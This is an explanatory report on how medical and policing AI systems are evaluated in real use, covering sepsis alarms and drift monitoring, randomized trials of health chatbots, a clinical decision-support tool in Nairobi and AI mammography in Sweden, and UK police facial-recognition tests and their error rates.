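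Even without an alarm, clinicians may decide to treat sepsis before a patient meets the formal definition. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert four hours before that "onset" would come, on average, three hours after the clinicians would have started treatment. Clinicians reading a short summary may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward, so the real gap is probably smaller, but it is still a good reason to measure warning time from the doctor's first action. On that measure, the median warning for correct alerts in the 2026 study ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. The study did not measure the alarm's effect on deaths.

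### Watching for drift

A model that passes a local test can still become less accurate as patients, medical practice or software change. If an emergency department starts giving antibiotics to more patients during a flu outbreak, a model that treats antibiotics as a warning sign will raise more alerts, even if sepsis is no more common. An analysis by the health news outlet STAT found that the predictive value of the first version of Epic's model had dropped significantly over time, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022).

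The easiest warning sign to monitor is the share of patients who trigger an alert, because measuring it doesn't require knowing which patients had sepsis. If that share rises from 18% to 25% in a month, somebody should find out why. But the alert rate can change without any change in how well the model ranks patients by risk. Earlier research cited by Kamran and colleagues found that Epic's model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, even though the number of alerts differed greatly between the two groups. The ranking can also get worse without affecting the alert rate.

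To detect that, doctors have to review charts, including those of patients who did not set off the alarm. This takes a lot of work because missed cases are rare. At the rate in the 2021 study, 200 charts without an alert would contain about 11 cases of sepsis. If the next 200 charts contained 15, the hospital could not tell whether the alarm had worsened or the difference was due to chance.

The hospital also has to decide what to do about a bad result. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, advises hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)). Switching off a sepsis alarm at night is risky if nurses rely on it, so they need a fallback, such as checking vital signs on a fixed schedule.

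### The FDA's position

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that support clinical decisions, and in January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on which programs are exempt. CITI Program, which trains researchers, says that alarms for urgent conditions, such as sepsis alerts, generally still count as devices. According to the National Law Review, the guidance is somewhat ambiguous because the FDA removed most but not all of the language that automatically made software for time-critical decisions subject to regulation.

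Part of the FDA's concern is automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That is weak support, and the Epic studies suggest that alert fatigue deserves at least as much attention, because staff who see seven false alerts for each correct one are more likely to learn to dismiss the alarm than to trust it blindly.

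The FDA has not yet settled how to measure a device's performance after release. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks what people measure in use, what should trigger a closer look and how they respond when performance declines, but says it is neither policy nor draft guidance. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which also asks about monitoring after release. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

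The most practical step so far is a contract for ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in use, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a method for evaluating devices over time where clinicians use them, but he gave no timetable. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. Staff may report a dramatic failure, but a nurse is unlikely to report a sepsis patient for whom no alarm sounded, so the missed cases will have to come from the hospitals' own records.

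## Medical AI tried with the public, clinicians and patients

The sepsis studies measured how well an alarm identified sick patients, but not whether having the alarm in a hospital helped more patients recover. Measuring that requires an impact evaluation. Researchers in Britain, Kenya and Sweden ran impact evaluations of medical AI by randomly assigning who got it.

| Who used the AI | Comparison group | Main outcome |
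|---|---|---|
| Members of the British public | People using a search engine or another usual source | Naming a relevant condition and choosing the right level of care |
| Clinicians in Nairobi | Colleagues without the AI | Clinical errors and, in a later trial, failed treatment |
| Radiologists in Sweden | Two radiologists reading each image without AI | Cancers that appear between screenings |

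Members of the public judged symptoms no better with a chatbot than without one. Clinicians made fewer errors with an AI assistant, but their patients did not do measurably better. Radiologists using AI found more cancers with less work.

### Chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford also led the review of 445 benchmarks discussed in the first section.

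Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios and answered as if the symptoms were their own. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

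The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
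|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group, who had no chatbot, were more likely to name a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.45 to 2.13. At that ratio, if 33 in 100 chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 46 in 100 people in the control group did.

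The level of care matters more for a patient's safety, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. With 600 answers per group, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of three or four percentage points in either direction. It is therefore good evidence that these chatbots did not help much, but not that they led people to choose worse care.

### Where the information went missing

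The models' apparent ability fell by about a quarter during the conversations, and users then left many of the relevant conditions the chatbot had mentioned out of their final answers. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations and found that the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, while users named one in at most 34.5% of their final answers.

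The first loss occurred largely because users left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of the bleeding around the brain in their scenario. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, so the difference is not simply the inconsistent advice that Bean and colleagues take it to be. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache started before recommending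 rest, and the model could have done the same.

The second loss occurred when users chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did only slightly better than they would have by picking from the suggestions at random. When asked why they chose as they did, some gave reasons that had little to do with medicine, such as that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

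The trial's participants were real users, but they responded to written scenarios rather than their own symptoms. They earned £2.25 and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Someone with chest pain could describe it in more detail than a scenario contains and would probably take more care, but might also panic. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse overall.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

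Developers often support claims about medical chatbots with scores on licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested whether such scores would have predicted the problem by giving the models 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, with scores above 60%. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

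Medical exam questions lack construct validity as a measure of how well a model helps patients, because they supply the relevant symptoms and a list of possible answers. They test medical knowledge, but not whether the model can get the facts from someone who does not know which symptoms matter.

Simulated patients hold a conversation, which seems to make them a better substitute, but they scored well above the human participants. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%.

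Simulated patients also failed to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, GPT-4o's users scored only about ten points higher at choosing the right level of care, compared with the 30 points expected if the simulation were a perfect guide. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated.

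One reason may be that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Real people differ in what they notice, what they think is worth mentioning and how much they trust a machine. The researchers tried only one set of instructions for the simulated patients, so a simulation built from records of real conversations might do better. But checking it would still require a trial with people.

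### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The three models in the Oxford trial were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether users would benefit or whether the gap between model and user would grow.

Tests from 2026 mostly leave out the users, so they do not settle the question. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes one test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, and compared its 960 responses with the judgement of three doctors. They found significant limitations in how it directed patients with acute problems to the right level of care.

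According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that people don't normally use the product this way, because it is designed for follow-up questions rather than a single answer. This criticism of the test is fair, but it does little to defend the product, since participants in the Oxford trial could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked and still did badly. John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA Health, told Advisory Board that developers should run a controlled trial before releasing a tool for such decisions.

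*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) supports part of OpenAI's objection. Its researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on similar cases. When they replaced the exam format with patient-style messages, average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. An exam format can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. However, the researchers supplied the messages, so the test could not show what real patients would have left out. The scores also can't be compared with the 56.3% from the Oxford trial, which used different cases and a different scale.

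A newer model could narrow the gap by asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Researchers would have to run a trial like the Oxford one to measure this. A trial listed by Syfrah, a website that reproduces clinical trial records, has a suitable design. It randomly assigns lay people to the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and compares their answers with those of the model alone and of doctors. The entry gives no results, and the evidence does not yet show whether the gap has narrowed.

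### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Professionals might use AI advice better than the public, since they know which facts matter. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this in ordinary practice. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's notes to GPT-4o each time a clinician finishes a key part of the record. A green tick means the model found no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes every decision.

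*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. To count errors, 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

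| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions, so their importance depends on how common the errors were. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If that was a 16% reduction, clinicians made a diagnostic error in about 35 of every 100 visits without the tool and about 29 with it. By the same calculation, visits with a treatment error fell from about 57 in 100 to 49. Both error rates are high, partly because the raters counted failures such as missing advice to the patient.

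When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). The raters did not know who had the tool, so their disagreement probably made the difference between the groups harder to detect rather than creating a false one.

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but now wrote down the answer would seem to have improved. This could explain part of the 32% reduction in history errors. It explains the drop in wrong prescriptions less convincingly, because even a brief note includes the prescription.

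### Getting clinicians to use the tool

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically, but in the first month 35% to 40% of visits still ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was similar whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, a comparison Penda could make because the tool ran silently for the control group.

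Staff then watched clinicians at work and found that when many used the tool at once, its responses arrived too late to be useful. Earlier testing had missed this fault. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. Penda also stopped the tool from recommending tests that its clinics did not offer, because those recommendations would have led clinicians to ignore the tool.

Penda began promoting the tool in March. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

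The main results cover only this later period. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, with an interval from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction. Penda's efforts were therefore probably essential, although the software also became faster at about the same time. The coaching also complicates the comparison, because it was aimed at clinicians who had the tool. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching would probably see a smaller benefit. It might also have longer visits, since the median time with a patient was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

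### OpenAI's role and the patients' recovery

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked for the company. Random assignment and raters who didn't know which group each note came from made it difficult to bias the error counts, but the authors could still choose what to emphasise. The abstract reports that all the surveyed clinicians with the tool thought it improved care, but omits that only 63% of them answered the survey and that patients' recovery did not significantly change.

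When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

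A young adult in the control group died after arriving with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool had produced several red alerts, but the clinician could not see them because it was running silently. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

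### An independent trial of the same tool

A second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), measured patient outcomes more carefully. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial.

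The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost contact with very few of them. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI group had the higher raw failure rate but lower adjusted odds because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 1,088 AI-group patients and 401 control patients, while the Pipeline clinic saw 90 and 585. If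 patients at Zimmerman were more likely to return regardless of who treated them, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. A smaller improvement could still be worthwhile, especially as the model cost about four US cents per patient. But they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalisation and death, and they decided not to extend the trial.

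In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, with 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20%. This trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so its results are probably closer to what another clinic would see.

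The comparison may understate the benefit because some of the control group may have already learned from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, and Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with access gradually triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt.

Based on the two studies, AI Consult probably improves records and some decisions, but its effect on health remains uncertain. An agency or hospital that measured only errors in the notes would have been much too confident that the tool improves health.

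### Breast screening in Sweden

In the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

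Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Their reading workload fell by 44%. But finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a woman with one may have surgery she didn't need.

The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the main outcome. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear in this period.

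| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (roughly 82 cancers against 93), but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial aimed to show that AI was not much worse than double reading, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The upper limit of 18% falls just inside that margin, so they can claim that AI-supported reading is an acceptable replacement for double reading, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

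The gain in sensitivity was significant, but finding only additional harmless tumours would also have raised sensitivity, without helping any woman. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval. With AI, that is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It is encouraging that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and that the AI group had fewer large interval cancers. Still, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the interval. Later screening rounds should help to show how many of the other additional cancers would have caused harm.

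The result applies to this way of dividing the work, but other trials have replaced one of the two radiologists with AI or given AI to a radiologist working alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of three such studies but advises against using the average because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

### Why random assignment matters

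Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her notice a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her account is credible, and post-deployment monitoring could collect hundreds like it, but none would show what the clinician would have done without the tool.

Comparing clinicians who choose to use a tool with those who don't can be misleading. If careful clinicians make errors in 25% of visits and careless ones in 35%, and only the careful ones sign up, the tool will appear to prevent ten errors per 100 visits even if it does nothing. Random assignment puts similar numbers of careful and careless clinicians in each group, apart from differences due to chance. It also balances characteristics that nobody recorded, which statistical adjustment cannot do.

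The number of clinicians assigned matters as much as the number of patients. Patients of one clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients of different clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues therefore assumed they would need 1.5 times as many patients, which made their target of 9,000 equivalent to about 6,000 independent patients. With only 103 clinicians, chance can also leave the groups uneven, as it did at Zimmerman and Pipeline.

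Studies without random assignment are still useful, particularly for checking whether a result holds in ordinary practice. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The effect was in the same direction as in the Swedish trial, and the study covered over four times as many women. On its own, the German study would leave more doubt than the trial about whether the two groups of women were alike.

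### Trials overtaken by new versions

Developers can release several new models while researchers are still completing one trial.

| Trial | Data collection | Results published | AI tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and the public | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| Penda's first study | January to April 2025 | July 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Independent trial at Penda | April to July 2025 | June 2026 | GPT-4o, May 2025 release |
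| Swedish breast screening | Enrolment from April 2021 to December 2022, then follow-up | January 2026 | Transpara 1.7 |

Random assignment caused little of the delay in the Oxford trial. The researchers collected all their data in eight weeks, and analysis, writing and publication took up most of the following 16 months. Regulators or companies that need an answer quickly could therefore run a similar trial within a few months. The Swedish researchers had less scope to shorten their trial because they had to wait for interval cancers to appear.

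Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. Some findings, such as clinicians' tendency to ignore alerts that arrive late, should still hold for later models, but error rates are more likely to change with each version.

How useful an old trial remains also depends on the task. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the Swedish trial's version of Transpara with version 2.1 on stored mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, so more of these cancers would have gone to two radiologists under the Swedish procedure. For interval cancers, the share with the top score hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%). Such a comparison can't show how radiologists would respond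 to the new version, but it gives a hospital some reason to think the trial's results still apply.

Nobody can update the Oxford trial in the same way. A new chatbot would ask different questions and get different answers, so replaying the old messages would not produce a realistic conversation. Developers would need new participants to test each major version. Penda has an easier option because its software can switch between models. At each upgrade, it could keep a randomly chosen group of clinicians on the old model for a few weeks and compare the two models, without taking the tool away from anyone.

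## Police facial recognition tested in the street

British police first tested live facial recognition on people who had not volunteered, in operations where officers could stop and arrest them. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten such tests between 2016 and 2019, and South Wales Police ran its own from May 2017 to March 2018. The Met now uses the technology about seven times a week. Its records cover millions of faces, far more than a study with volunteers could, but the Met cannot tell from them how many wanted people the cameras miss.

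### From a face to an alert

Before an operation, police compile a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they are looking for. Software finds each face in the live video, compares it with every photograph on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches the threshold the police set, officers receive an alert showing the two faces side by side. They then decide whether to stop the person.

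A lower threshold catches more wanted people but produces more false alerts. A longer watchlist gives the software more chances to wrongly match a passer-by to someone on it, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts. The Met's watchlists have grown from 42 images at a Remembrance Sunday ceremony in 2017 to more than 18,000 in 2026.

### What observers saw in London

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched the last six of the Met's ten tests, in the control room and on the street. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) records 46 alerts, 42 of which they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 of the 42 as not credible and tried to stop the person flagged in each of the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22. The software had matched eight of the 22 correctly and 14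 incorrectly.

These counts support at least three different error rates.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Alerts that officers dismissed, out of all alerts | 16 ÷ 42 = 38% |
| Wrong matches, out of people whose identity officers checked | 14 ÷ 22 = 64% |
| Alerts not confirmed as correct, out of all alerts | 34 ÷ 42 = 81% |

The first follows the definition that independent evaluators used for the South Wales trials, in which a match is false if the officer reviewing it judges it false. The press preferred the third. In *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, Thompson (2019) described the system as 81% inaccurate and reported that the Met attacked the findings. The Met had earlier declined a chance to reply in the report. The 81% counts all 20 unchecked alerts as errors, though some may have been correct. The true share of false alerts was somewhere between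 33% (14 of 42) and 81%.

The officers' judgement was also poor. They looked at both pictures before each of the 22 stops and were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. A human check protects the public only if officers are willing to reject the software's suggestion, but at one test in Romford, officers on the street with handheld devices often overruled colleagues in the control room who had decided against a stop.

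Even a correct match could lead to an unjustified stop. Staff had to assemble the watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. The software flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for less serious offences.

### Trials, operations and consent

Fussey and Murray call the events "test deployments" rather than "trials" because the police were looking for real suspects throughout. The government's Biometrics Commissioner told Parliament that police tend to regard a trial as trying something out before using it operationally. He thought a trial should end with an evidence-based decision about whether to go ahead. Fussey and Murray found that the Met had planned how to measure the software's accuracy but had no clear plan for finding out whether it helped the police.

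An ethics panel that advises on policing in London argued that the Met could have measured accuracy in a simulation with people who had consented. Police in Berlin used a watchlist of volunteers. The Met tried a volunteers-only test in April 2019, after its ten public tests, and its evaluators said it taught them little about policing. Volunteers are enough to measure the software's accuracy, but officers would probably not have overruled each other in the same way if nobody had been at risk of arrest. This is a reason to observe live operations at some stage, but not to start with them.

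Research and policing conflict most over consent. The Met put up signs and handed out leaflets, and at nearly every test people could read a sign before they came within range of the cameras. But the signs said little about the purpose of the operation or whom the police were looking for. Avoiding the cameras could mean crossing the road or taking an 18-minute detour. People can refuse to take part in a research study, but police treated some people who turned away from the cameras as suspicious. The Register (2019) reported that the Met fined a man who had covered his face during one test. EU law lets police test some AI without consent, but only if the test has no negative effect on the people involved.

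### The Bridges judgment

Ed Bridges took South Wales Police to court over its trials. According to Fussey and Murray (2023), he believed the force had scanned his face at a peaceful protest against the arms trade and while he was Christmas shopping. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate as a result. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

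The third point matters most for testing. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their actions affect equality between groups. The court found that South Wales Police had never properly checked whether the software was biased, either itself or through an independent body. The court did not find that the software was in fact biased. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose its training data. The court found this understandable but held that it did not release the police from their duty.

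The judgment did not ban facial recognition, and the court rejected the argument that its use on Bridges was disproportionate. In practice, the judgment required police forces to obtain evidence about bias even if they could not inspect the software. US agencies face the same problem with vendors' products and can also solve it by testing the outputs.

### Volunteers in the crowd

Police cannot measure missed matches during a live operation. If the software fails to recognise a wanted man who walks past, it raises no alert, and nobody knows he was there. To calculate the share of wanted people the software recognises, the force would need to know how many of them walked past.

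At the end of 2021, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test their facial recognition systems. NPL sent 405 people into the crowds at five police operations in London and Cardiff (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). Most were hired from agencies for film extras, and the rest were police cadets, some as young as 12. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times and had a barcode scanned after each pass, so NPL knew who had gone by and when.

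The volunteers were not on the live watchlist, so they did not distract the police. NPL saved the video and later replayed it against a watchlist of the volunteers' photographs mixed with about 178,000 police custody photographs. To measure false matches, it ran the video again with only the custody photographs on the list, so that any alert for a volunteer was an error. The long list made errors common enough to study, and NPL scaled the results down to estimate the rate for a watchlist of normal size.

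| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False matches with 178,000 images | Estimated false matches with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | None | Fewer than 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | About 1 in 1,500 |

When NPL adjusted the software to accept more of the faces in the video, the recognition rate at a match threshold of 0.60 rose to 89%, with slightly more false matches.

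These figures may overstate how well the software performs in police use. NPL photographed the volunteers in good light around the time of their walks, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. It also asked them not to look down at their phones, while a wanted person may deliberately hide from the camera. However, NPL worked from compressed video, which may have made recognition harder than in live use.

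### Laboratory rankings and street conditions

The best-known laboratory tests of face recognition come from NIST, the US standards institute that also ran the chatbot pilot. Fussey and Murray report that its 2018 round tested 127 algorithms on a collection of more than 24 million images. Tests on this scale can rank products and measure rare errors precisely. NIST also found that algorithms differed widely in how well they recognised people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. But an algorithm that does well on still photographs may not do well on live video.

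NPL also took still photographs of the volunteers, including selfies and casual outdoor snaps, and searched for them in the same large database. The software ranked the right person first in all of about 4,000 searches. On the street, the same software recognised the same people in at most 89% of passes at the default threshold. The comparison is not exact, because the photo search had no threshold to meet, but much of the gap came from street conditions. On the busiest day, the system recognised 77% of passes by people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of passes by taller people, probably because others in the crowd hid the shorter ones.

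In Cardiff, the cameras failed in 33°C heat. Police replaced them with a single camera that they had no time to set up properly, and recognition fell sharply. NPL restored it by replaying the video with different settings. Officers in a live operation could not have done this for people who had already gone past.

The street footage has since become a benchmark. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers replayed it to a rival system, which also recognised 89% of the volunteers at a threshold used by some police. Reusing the video is cheap and makes the two products easy to compare. But all five days were bright and sunny, so neither result is much evidence of how well the systems work in rain or low light.

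### False alerts per face and per alert

People who argue about false alerts often divide the same number by different totals. Mansfield reports that earlier versions of the Met's software recognised about 72% of the people on the watchlist who walked past, and gave one false alert for every 1,000 other people. If 10,000 people pass the cameras and three of them are on the list, the police will get about two correct alerts and ten false ones. The police can truthfully report the false alerts as 0.1% of passers-by, and a campaigner can truthfully report them as 83% of all alerts.

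The rate of false alerts per face scanned is a pedestrian's chance of being flagged by mistake. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which, as with the sepsis alarm, depends heavily on how rare the true cases are.

The Metropolitan Police publishes the number of alerts and the number of faces scanned for every operation, which is far more detail than US agencies give about their testing. On 9 January 2026 in Croydon, south London, one of nine alerts was false, or 11%. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives the false alert rate that day as 0.01%, because it divides the one false alert by the roughly 7,720 faces scanned.

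Over the longer period from January to June 2026, the false alert rate was low, whether measured per face or per alert. The log's entries for those months add up to 178 operations, about 3.0 million faces, 1,674 alerts and ten confirmed false alerts. That is one false alert per 300,000 faces, or one per 167 alerts. Police recorded about 30 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of those were wrong, 2.4% of alerts would have been false. The number of faces is an estimate and may count the same person many times, such as a commuter who regularly passes the cameras.

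The previous year was similar. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year covered by the Met's 2025 annual report.

The improvement comes partly from better software and partly from a stricter threshold. The Met now uses a threshold of 0.64, at which the system failed to recognise NPL's volunteers on about one pass in five. If that rate holds in daily use, the roughly 1,660 correct alerts in the first half of 2026 imply about 440 missed matches, which the log does not record.

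### What zero errors can prove

Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts with no false positives, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The true error rate could still be above zero, and a simple rule gives the highest rate that is plausible after such a record.

1. Let *p* be the true chance of an error in each trial. The chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
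2. Find the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%, by setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. If *p* were any higher, a perfect record would be too lucky to be believable.
3. Take logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/*n*. For Sussex it is 3 ÷ 61, or about 5%, so the record is consistent with both perfect software and software that gets one alert in 20 wrong.

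The bound is much looser for a small group within a crowd. If 15,000 people pass the cameras without a false alert, the crowd's false alert rate is probably below 3 ÷ 15,000, or 1 in 5,000. If 2% of the crowd belongs to an ethnic minority, the police have tested only 300 people from that group, and the bound for them is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 in 100. The false alert rate could be 50 times higher for the minority without anyone noticing that day.

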